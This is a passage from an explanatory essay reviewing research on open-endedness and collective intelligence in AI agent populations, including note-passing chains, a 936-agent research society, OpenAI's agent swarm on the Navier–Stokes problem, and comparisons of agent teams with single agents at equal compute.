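A system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and possible for that observer to learn from. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) illustrates this with a student who reads the papers of a research lab. Let *L*(*t*, *T*) be the student's error in predicting paper *T* after reading the first *t* papers. The definition has two parts:

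- Novelty: for a fixed *t*, there is always some later paper with a larger error than any given one. What the student knows now becomes less and less adequate.
- Learnability: for a fixed *T*, the error falls as *t* grows. Reading more of the earlier papers helps.

A lab that keeps publishing small variations on one result fails the first condition. A stream of random digits fails the second, because earlier digits never help to predict later ones. Both conditions depend on the observer, since work that surprises a student may be routine to an expert.

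*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) requires only that an open-ended process produce something new after any given moment, however late. No finite experiment can establish this, because even a long run can show only that novelty has not yet levelled off.

None of the evolutionary systems described here has shown even that over a long period. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds, about two weeks on SWE-bench, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would have kept improving. In Oved and colleagues' comparison, evolution was still gaining when the budget ran out, but a rising score on a fixed task is weak evidence of novelty because the programs may be refining one idea. A score such as the share of tests passed also has a maximum. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* calls Hyperagents fully open-ended, but the term there refers to what the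 system can modify, which doesn't show that it will keep producing inventions indefinitely.

Gideoni and colleagues call the open-endedness of current systems "confined". Different search methods often reach similar results when the problem is formulated the same way, and progress resumes when someone changes the formulation. To go further without human help, a system would have to invent new problems as well as new solutions. For future work, Zhang and colleagues suggest evolving the tasks alongside the agents.

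## Whether agents build on one another's findings

A program search archive holds working programs, which another copy can run immediately. Much of what researchers learn takes other forms, such as explanations, failed approaches and odd results that nobody understands yet. A collective brain has to pass these on too, because culture accumulates only if later trials build on earlier findings.

Suppose each generation of agents adds ten findings and keeps 90% of those it inherits. The stock of findings levels off at 100, when each generation loses as many as it adds. It levels off at 1,000 if each generation keeps 99%, and at 20 if each keeps half. Doubling the number of trials can at best double the stock, but cutting the loss from 10% to 1% multiplies it by ten.

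### Through weights or through text

A finding that one copy makes during a run can reach the others as text, with some loss (Henrich's α), or through the weights, if developers train the model on it. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) describes a system that uses both routes. Small models with one to four billion parameters solve mathematics problems, and the system accepts a solution only if all the other models judge it correct. It repeatedly stores the best accepted solutions and trains the models on them. Average scores on four tests rose by between 9 and 19 points, depending on the model. Removing the mutual checking lowered the overall average the most, from 54.8% to 37.8%. Training evidently needs a filter, since it can put errors into the weights as easily as discoveries. The average was 45.5% without training on the solutions and 49.6% without the stored record.

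Models that learn from other models' text also tend to lose rare knowledge. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, describes a line of models, each trained partly on its predecessor's output and partly on fresh human text. In the long run, the share of knowledge that the line holds is

share held = φ / (1 − (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − *u*))

Here φ is the share that fresh text supplies in each generation, σ is the share of the rest that survives copying, and *u* is the share of facts that change between generations. With φ = 0.1, σ = 0.9 and no facts changing (*u* = 0), the line ends up with 53% of the knowledge. It also ends up with 53% if copying is perfect (σ = 1) and a tenth of the facts change each generation (*u* = 0.1), but then it also passes on facts that are no longer true.

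In Le's tests on small models, a simple word-prediction model trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* kept only 20% of its rare words after 12 generations without fresh text, but 75% when 30% of each generation's text was fresh. In another test, set in a world of invented facts, models that inherited their predecessor's weights remembered more while the facts stayed the same but gave more outdated answers when they changed.

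### What a chain of notes loses

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) reports the most informative test of the text route, which used 56 small text games with hidden rules. An agent explores a game for one "life", which ends when it reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a fatal rule. Each life is scored from 0 to 5. The rules of each game fit into 300 characters, and agents that receive a good statement of them almost always win. The layout changes between lives, so a successor needs the rules and cannot just repeat its predecessor's moves.

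Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that each played one life and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models tested, including GPT-6 Astra, learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had done after four lives. For the other two, the chain did worse than that.

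Two further chains helped to locate the loss. These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where its loss was largest:

| What the next agent receives | What the writer of the note can read | Average score in lives 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The full record of all lives so far | 3.47 |
| The full record of all earlier lives | (no note) | 4.29 |
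| Its own memory, as the same agent plays on | (no note) | 4.24 |

A new agent given the full record did as well as the agent whose experience it recorded. Copies have an advantage over people in this respect, because no scientist can hand a successor everything they have seen, although the record has to fit into the successor's context. The 300-character limit on notes caused some loss, but most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one.

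Liu attributes the loss to rules that an agent can discover only by comparing several lives. An agent that has seen only one life doesn't know which odd observations matter and leaves them out of what it writes, so the next agent can't compare them with its own. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 points in the chain on games that the single agent solved within two lives, but 1.01 points on games that the single agent solved after the fourth life or never. The loss is therefore greatest for discoveries that need evidence from several members, which a collective brain should be best at making.

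GPT-6.1 Sol's notes also stopped improving. A fact that was correct in one note was still correct in the next 89% of the time, and a missing fact appeared in the next note 14% of the time. At those rates, gains and losses balance when a note contains about 56% of the facts, and the actual notes levelled off at 50%. Asking for evidence or a structured list made little difference. Notes of 1,500 characters helped a lot, probably because they had room for unexplained observations. Liu recommends storing the full record and writing every new summary from it.

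Agents lose information even when they only have to pass it on. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) sent a 195-word news article down chains of 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, asking each copy to share the important parts with the next. Of 26 details in the article, 8.8 survived on average, and most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, but half of the hedges disappeared at the first step. In another test, ten versions of a text about sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, all ten expressed about the same moderate confidence. An agent at the end of such a chain can't tell a guess from an established result, which makes it hard to decide what to build on.

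Some of this loss comes from the instruction, which invites the copies to summarise. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment with a similar chain but left out the instruction telling agents to be as accurate as possible. Without it, the text drifted from the original significantly faster.

Language models preserve code better than prose when they edit it repeatedly. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models make ten changes to a document and reverse each one, which should have restored the original. Across 52 kinds of document, the three best models had corrupted about 25% of the content after these 20 steps, or roughly 1.4% per step. But 17 of the 19 models did practically no damage to Python code. This may be one reason evolutionary search, which passes on programs, accumulates improvements so well.

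Agents can also learn things from others that they could not have invented. In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of agents developed their own languages and passed some of them on to new agents, including agents that could not construct such a language alone. This kind of learning is part of cumulative culture, but the languages would also have to keep improving as they pass from agent to agent.

### A scientific community of 936 agents

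*A Society of AI Scientists*, by Ahmad, Schmidgall, Buehler and colleagues, is the largest test so far of whether agents build on one another's research. It appeared on November 19, 2026 and has 43 authors, according to *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026). Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server, where they published 936 studies with code and data. They also exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. The people running the laboratories provided hardware, budgets and research topics but left the coding, debugging and writing to the agents. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, so the population was mixed but included many near-copies. Most of the experiments trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion parameters.

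The agents were good at checking results. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Agents also recomputed headline findings from the saved data, and every claim they tested held up. The community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, and agents cited them just as often. Sharing negative results can save others from repeating a failed approach.

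Agents did much worse when they judged a paper from its text alone. One laboratory founded a journal in the last week, and the journal's text-only reviewers caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because these stated the limitation. An agent acting as guest editor then turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. The study's main conclusion was overturned by 77 of the 156 criticisms that reviewers had called major and by 24 of the 120 they had called minor. A reader could not have known which major criticisms to believe without running the scripts.

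Maier notes that agents built on the same model families shared blind spots. Torres describes another preprint server for agents, MoltJournal, which tries to reduce this problem by choosing reviewers from different model families where possible.

Agents were even worse at interpreting their results. In 68% of 552 abstracts with null results, they treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. Anyone who believed those abstracts might abandon ideas that nobody had ruled out. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries, and one plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

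The agents showed little sign of building on one another's findings. Their chains of citations were no deeper than a random baseline would predict. Such chains form even by chance. If each of 936 studies cited one earlier study at random, the last would typically be about seven citations away from the first. Citing earlier work is therefore not enough to show that a community develops an idea step by step.

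The agents also had trouble keeping several lines of work going. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring, much like people in fully connected groups and swarm agents that follow a majority.

### How fair the comparison with human papers is

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's but introduced far fewer new concepts. The finding about new concepts is based largely on the agents' biggest topic, continual learning, which is the study of how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies on this topic with 166 human papers from major conferences.

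| Share of papers that | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and stopped there. When agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

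The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because conferences select papers partly for novelty. Suppose conferences accept a quarter of submissions. If 90% of accepted papers contain something new and no rejected papers do, only 22.5% of all submissions contain something new, hardly more than the agents' 20%. That case is extreme, since people rarely submit a paper to a leading conference without proposing something. If half of the rejected papers also contain something new, the share is 60%. Selection could thus explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

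The two groups also had different resources and incentives. The agents had twelve weeks and small models to experiment on, and their community rewarded negative results and careful checks. A researcher who wants a paper at a top conference has strong reasons to present a new method and name it.

A second comparison avoids the selection problem by using 202 ordinary human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models, given no information about authorship, rated the agents' studies 0.39 points lower than the preprints on novelty and 0.30 lower on significance, on a ten-point scale. The agents' studies scored about two points higher on rigour and on keeping claims in line with the evidence. However, their overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly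 from the human preprints.

This smaller novelty gap may not be the more accurate one. The Gemini judges read only text, and Ahmad and colleagues found that all 21 hosted text-only judges they tested failed a basic check with scrambled text. Counting new methods and benchmarks is cruder than rating novelty, but a fluent style is less likely to distort the count.

Neither comparison can show whether contact helped, because the human papers don't indicate what the same agents would have produced in isolation. The citation chains and the trials with visible scores are better evidence on that question, and both are evidence against this population having worked as a collective brain.

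### Smaller groups with a shared literature

A smaller system called Station had more success. It is a research environment in which agents choose their own directions, run experiments, publish papers and read one another's work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave six Station agents, running on models from three companies, the questions behind three prominent machine-learning papers but withheld the results. The agents had no internet access. They then counted how many of the original findings the agents had rediscovered, and compared this count with those of two centrally directed systems that had the same amount of time for experiments.

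| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, with three different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a game-playing AI forms plans | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1% to 19.2% |
| Whether language models' outputs have a simple structure | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4% to 37.0% |
| How a type of neural network represents time | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0% to 11.1% |

Two rules encouraged persistence. A supervising agent held the others to their chosen direction for a minimum period, and every 50 steps each agent had to reassess whether its work was worth continuing. Without these rules, the score on the first question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, still far above the other systems' scores. The rest of the lead could come from the shared literature, the mixture of models or the freedom to choose directions, and this test doesn't separate their effects. The models may also have seen some of the original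 papers in training, but that would have helped the other systems too.

Even so, Du and Chung conclude that the findings Station's agents missed often required sustained effort to build on earlier discoveries. On the first question, the agents located signs of the AI's plans but had less success using them to change its behaviour, and they never discovered that it plans in two directions. On the second, they found nearly all the basic structure but few of its uses.

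Mathematics gives Station's agents clearer feedback. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) reports new results on five problems. For one of them, the agents found exact arrangements of 604 spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve had reached 593. The agents also proved theorems that explain how some of their constructions work. Later agents or mathematicians can build on these explanations more easily than on a list of coordinates.

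### Culture in a simulated world

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, examines what accumulates when agents mainly have to survive, whereas research agents receive a goal from people. Each run starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. They move, eat, send messages, reproduce, and steal or share energy, and they live for at most 100 time steps. All use the same 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose weights never change.

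In *TerraLingua*, agents can leave written notes, called artifacts, that others can read, edit, carry or destroy. The notes outlast their writers, so they are the main way knowledge passes between generations. In one run, early proposals to cooperate led to a protocol for sharing energy, and later to a master plan that drew on other agents' maps of food.

The researchers ran eight versions of the world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. In the standard version, food was scarce, agents remembered little and the prompt gave them only minimal motivation. Six of the versions show the main pattern:

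| Version | Average time steps survived | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Prompt gives no motivation | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps and food is plentiful | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents cannot see existing notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |

Agents told to be creative wrote many notes but neglected to find food, and their populations soon died out. Giving agents a longer memory also did harm, perhaps because they handled longer prompts poorly. Populations that could not see existing notes lived longest and wrote many notes in total, but these rarely built on earlier ones. That is almost inevitable when agents cannot see earlier notes, but it confirms that writing many notes is not evidence of accumulation.

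To measure accumulation, the researchers had a Claude model trace which notes drew on which earlier ones. The longest chain averaged 175 notes in the standard version and 102 in the version with plentiful food. They take this as evidence that agents with plenty of food built less systematically on earlier work. But the standard populations survived four times as long. Their longest chains grew by about 10 notes per 100 time steps, compared with 24 where food was plentiful, so the difference in length may only reflect how long the populations lasted.

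Long lines of descent also do not guarantee much progress. In the standard version, only 0.4% of notes received a medium or high score for novelty, and most scored zero. Human culture also consists largely of small variations, but nobody measured whether later notes helped agents survive better than earlier ones did.

*TerraLingua* concludes that scale, intelligence or creativity alone does not lead to cumulative development, and that populations must also survive, keep their mental load manageable and share a lasting record. The experiments support this most clearly for creativity. Every experiment used the same model and started with 20 agents, so they did not test whether a more capable model or a much larger population would accumulate more.

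## Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used a more capable model and a much larger population of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes 10,000 autonomous agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

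### What the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For a fluid with velocity *u*, pressure *p* and a constant density of 1, the main equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + ν∇²*u* + *f*

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side contains the forces that cause it, which come from differences in pressure, from viscosity (friction inside the fluid, with strength ν) and from outside (*f*). A second equation, ∇ · *u* = 0, means that the fluid can't be compressed.

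The problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. If it doesn't, it can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so a singularity would show that the equations sometimes stop describing them. Viscosity tends to smooth motion out, but nobody had proved that it always prevents a singularity. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but not that they stay smooth.

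The official problem has four versions. Versions A and B state that a flow without any outside force always stays smooth, in unlimited space and in space that repeats. Versions C and D state that some smooth flow under a smooth force breaks down in each of those settings. OpenAI's agents proved C and D. In their solution, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches into a thin thread, spinning faster and faster until its speed becomes infinite. The proof settles the prize problem, but not whether a fluid without an outside force can break down in the same way.

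Rearranging the main equation shows where the difficulty lies:

*f* = ∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* + ∇*p* − ν∇²*u*

Anyone can write down a flow that reaches infinite speed and use this formula to calculate the force it needs, but that force normally becomes infinite too. In the agents' solution, the terms on the right grow without limit but cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth. The energy also stays finite, because the fast region shrinks. If the region halves in every dimension while the fluid in it moves twice as fast, it has an eighth of the volume and four times the energy per unit of volume, so its total energy halves.

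### How OpenAI organised the work

OpenAI began training the new model on August 28 and describes it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On September 1, the company's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They set the model to work on all the open ones and on several other problems, some of them easier.

The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups of different sizes, and agents could communicate only within their own group. Some groups received versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others received C and D. This ensured that some agents would look for a breakdown even if the model, given a choice, would nearly always have tried to prove that flows stay smooth.

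One of the easier problems was the same question for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that a smooth flow can develop a singularity even without an outside force. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. It moved agents to Navier–Stokes from the other Millennium problems and gave them the solution to the Euler problem in their prompts. When a further-trained version of the model became available, OpenAI switched the agents to it.

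OpenAI also encouraged the groups to explore different approaches. After a while, it used Codex, its coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from each group, then passed them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and had received such prompts. Like the pairs of students in Derex and Boyd's experiment, the groups worked apart before sharing their findings. But OpenAI did not report a comparison with groups that shared everything from the start.

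The agents reached their solution on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agent started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it by computer. This check came after the agents had reached their solution, so it did not help them tell it apart from the failed attempts. OpenAI hasn't explained how the agents recognised a promising argument before then, which is harder than checking a formal proof.

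OpenAI published totals for the Navier–Stokes work and for the whole effort, and the rest of this table follows from them:

| | Navier–Stokes | Other problems | Whole effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 2.7 million | 2.2 million | 4.9 million |
| Output tokens | 130 billion | 170 billion | 300 billion |
| Output tokens per message | 48,000 | 77,000 | 61,000 |

The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote the equivalent of about 36,000 words for every message they sent, so they spent most of their effort on their own work. If 10,000 agents had run for all 88 hours, each would have written 13 million tokens and sent a message about every 20 minutes. These averages are rough because the number of agents changed during the run and the totals may include other groups that worked on the problem.

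Even at this rate, no agent could have read every message. At only 100 tokens each, the 2.7 million messages would have totaled 270 million tokens, about 20 times as many as each agent wrote. The system must have sent each agent only some of the messages, or the agents must have chosen which to read. In Colas and colleagues' invention game, that selection produced nearly all of the advantage of the best programs for sharing. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the selection worked here, how many groups there were, whether agents had leaders or fixed roles, or how they divided the proof among themselves.

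Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the millions of dollars. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share of those tokens would cost $6.5 million at that price, but OpenAI's costs for an unreleased model could be quite different.

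### What the size of the swarm contributed

OpenAI's account doesn't include a run on the full Navier–Stokes problem with fewer agents, or one with 10,000 copies of an older model. The model, the number of agents, the starting material and the human guidance all differed from earlier attempts, so the success doesn't show how much each one mattered.

The coverage formula shows that one success is weak evidence of how many agents were needed. If each agent independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the decisive idea, 10,000 agents would almost certainly find it, while 100 agents would have less than a 10% chance. If each agent's chance were instead 1 in 20, 100 agents would already have a 99% chance, and the other 9,900 would add almost nothing. OpenAI's result would be expected in either case.

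The Euler proof is the closest thing to a test with a smaller group. It took about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. At that rate, a hundred copies of the new model could solve a major problem in two days, which suggests that the model's ability mattered a great deal. But Euler is a different problem, and the Navier–Stokes agents started from the Euler solution.

Using many agents did not guarantee success on the other problems. Agents used 170 billion tokens on them, and the Euler proof is the only other solution that OpenAI announced with this result. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI stopped most of those efforts early to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. But it chose Navier–Stokes after seeing where its agents were making progress, so this run is not typical of what 10,000 agents can do.

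More agents could at least have made the work faster. At the same average pace, one agent would need about 100 years to write 130 billion tokens. How much time extra agents save depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. If that share is *s*, and *N* agents divide the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one agent by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

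| Share of work that must happen in order | Speed-up with 100 agents | Speed-up with 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 99 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 50 | 99 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 |

If 1% of the work on a proof has to be done one step at a time, ten thousand agents finish only about twice as fast as a hundred. The share may well be higher than 1%, because mathematicians usually can't work out the details of an argument until they have its main idea. This calculation assumes a fixed amount of work, though, and a large swarm can also help by trying many main ideas at once.

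The clearest sign of a collective brain is that agents built on earlier improvements, which the society of 936 AI scientists seldom did. A hundred agents solved the Euler problem, other agents started from that solution, and the group that succeeded also used findings from several groups. But people decided when to share, chose which problem to pursue and moved the agents to it. It is also unclear how much of the Euler proof the final proof uses, because the two seem to rely on different methods.

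The rumour also contributed. Willison compares it with computer security, where hearing that a program has an unknown flaw can be enough for someone to find the flaw with AI agents. A rumour of success makes it easier to justify spending millions of dollars on a problem that might otherwise seem out of reach, even though the rumour contains no step of a proof.

### Two mathematicians working with AI

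The rumour concerned two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster at New York University and Levent Alpöge at Anthropic. They had worked for almost a year with Claude and Codex, mainly using GPT-5.6 Sol, and made their breakthrough on August 15. They had solved the Euler problem with an outside force, so the rumour about Millennium problems was at least partly wrong.

According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa first developed this approach, known as forcing. OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said its agents solved the Euler problem by completely different means. The agents could read stored web pages, so they may have learned about forcing from earlier human work. If so, the swarm built on human culture as well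 as its own findings.

Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and then adopted their method. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts they had put into Codex. OpenAI recognises their priority on the forced Euler problem and denies seeing their work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck also denied trying to strip Alpöge of credit and apologised for one remark.

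The two projects differ in too many ways for a clear comparison between a swarm and a small team. OpenAI had a stronger model and solved the harder problem in days, while Buckmaster and Alpöge had more time and supplied their own expertise throughout. Epoch AI equates 240,000 tokens with a person's working day. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes agents' output equals over 2,000 working years of one person's thinking. Two mathematicians with older models came close to the same subject in less than one year, so expert guidance may replace a great deal of undirected search.

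Alpöge later worked on another Millennium problem with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude moved far ahead near the end. OpenAI had divided the job of guiding the approach among its researchers, Codex and separate groups of agents. This difference doesn't show that one copy outperformed a swarm, because one person can direct any number of copies.

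### A task that divides into separate parts

The size of a population of agents is easier to interpret when the agents can work on separate pieces of a problem. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (October 2026) describes such a case. OpenAI worked on an atlas of the mouse brain with the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the California institute Scripps Research. *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* (Wigdor, Rohani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the atlas's makers disabled 1,947 genes linked to disease and measured the effects on gene activity in more than 7.7 million cells.

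EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that 1,946 agents running on GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model, completed the analysis in 32 minutes. 凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026) explains that the agents separately analysed how cells had responded, searched the scientific literature and connected the results with what biologists already knew. The system then combined their work into a "reasoning atlas" linking genes, cell responses, earlier research and possible mechanisms.

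An agent can study one gene's effects without waiting for the results on another, so very little of the work before the final step has to be done in order. If all the agents were busy for the full 32 minutes, they did about 1,040 hours of work, which would take a single agent 43 days. The researchers estimate that a person would need several months to a year, but they based this on assumed reading times and did not time anyone.

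The agents also work from different data and papers because they study different genes. This should make their errors less alike than if they all worked from one prompt, although any habit of misreading biological evidence would still affect them all. In one lead, disabling the gene Dctn1 increased the activity of genes involved in making cholesterol, so the researchers suggested a possible connection between cholesterol transport and the loss of nerve cells. Only laboratory experiments can test that idea, and they will take much longer than 32 minutes, so the agents can produce hypotheses far faster than biologists can find out which are right.

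The researchers compared reports from many agents with reports from a single agent. Experts read 20 pairs without knowing which system had written each report, and gave 60 judgments. They preferred the report from many agents in 45 cases and the one from a single agent in 10, with five ties. The margin is large, although judgments about the same pair are not fully independent. But the experts judged how novel, well supported and worth pursuing the explanations seemed, so their preferences don't establish that the explanations were correct.

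On the largest workload, the swarm cited over 700 sources and the single agent cited 11. The swarm evidently covered much more of the literature, but it probably also used far more computing. To show that dividing the work among agents was itself an advantage, the researchers would have had to give the single agent the same amount of computing.

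## Many agents against one agent with the same computing budget

A team of agents usually uses more computing than one agent, so a higher score doesn't show that working together helped. If five agents answer a question and then revise their answers twice after reading one another's, they call the model 15 times in total. A single agent could use the same computing to answer 15 times and give the most common answer, or to think longer before answering.

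*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) compares making one agent stronger with running more agents on the same computing budget. Suppose an agent has a small edge over a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, proportional to *x*^γ, where *x* is the agent's share of the budget. Splitting the budget equally among *N* agents divides each agent's edge by *N*^γ, while averaging their independent votes reduces the noise by a factor of √*N*. Splitting therefore improves accuracy only if γ is below ½.

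With γ = ¼ and 16 agents, each agent's edge halves but the noise falls to a quarter, so the team does better than a single agent. If the agents' votes have a correlation of 0.5, however, the 16 votes are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones by the Kish formula. The noise then falls by a factor of only 1.4, which is too little to offset the halved edge, so the single agent does better.

### How much of a team's lead is spending

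The best-known figures in favour of teams come from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025. In Claude Research, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 plans the work and starts several agents running Claude Sonnet 4, which search in parallel, each with its own context, and report back. The team outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90% on Anthropic's internal test. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team split the request into separate tasks and found the answers, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

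Anthropic attributes the advantage mainly to using enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. These are correlations from a different test, so they don't show what Opus 4 would have scored alone with the team's budget. The estimate that a team uses 3.75 times as many tokens as one agent comes from Anthropic's figures for typical use, not from the internal test.

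A single agent may also be unable to use a budget that large. The lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory because the system cuts off its context beyond 200,000 tokens. Several agents with separate contexts can together read far more than that. A team may therefore be a good way to use more tokens on a broad search, even if its members contribute little to one another's work. Anthropic considered teams a poor fit for most coding and for tasks whose parts depend heavily on one another.

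### Gains and losses under a shared cap

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared teams with single agents under the same limit on total steps. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- Independent agents did not communicate, and an aggregator joined their outputs together.
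- Centralised agents worked under an orchestrator that assigned tasks and checked results.
- Decentralised agents debated with one another until they agreed.
- Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents.

With six tests, and one model unavailable for two of them, this made 260 configurations. Prompts and tools were the same throughout. Because the limit applied to the whole team, each member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives the average change in success rate relative to a single agent:

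| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software issues | −2% | −15% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, agents could look into different sources at the same time, while a single agent worked through news and company filings one after another. In Minecraft, a single agent made an object in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages used up steps.

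Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. For 94% of configurations on the software and command-line tests, this rule correctly predicted whether a team would help. But teams seldom helped on those tests, so always predicting no gain would probably have been right quite often too. Each configuration also had only 20 tasks, so a single task changed the success rate by five percentage points.

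The averages for the other four tests fit the threshold only loosely. Single agents succeeded on 34.9% of the financial tasks, where teams gained most, and on 56.8% of the Minecraft tasks, where teams lost most. They succeeded on 62.9% of the office tasks, yet decentralised teams still gained a little there. With so few tests, it is hard to tell whether teams do worse because the single agent is already strong or because the task doesn't divide well. A high single-agent score also limits the possible relative gain, since a success rate of 56.8% can rise by at most 76% before it reaches 100%. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that the statistical effect behind the threshold disappears after a correction for related results, and Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule rather than a universal principle.

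Independent teams did especially badly at web search and in Minecraft, but their aggregator neither compared the outputs nor took a vote, so these results are weak evidence about how independent attempts would perform with a checker. The losses in software may depend on how agents divide the work. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports a much larger drop, with leading coding agents losing nearly half their capability when two of them shared a task.

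### Multi-hop questions with equal thinking

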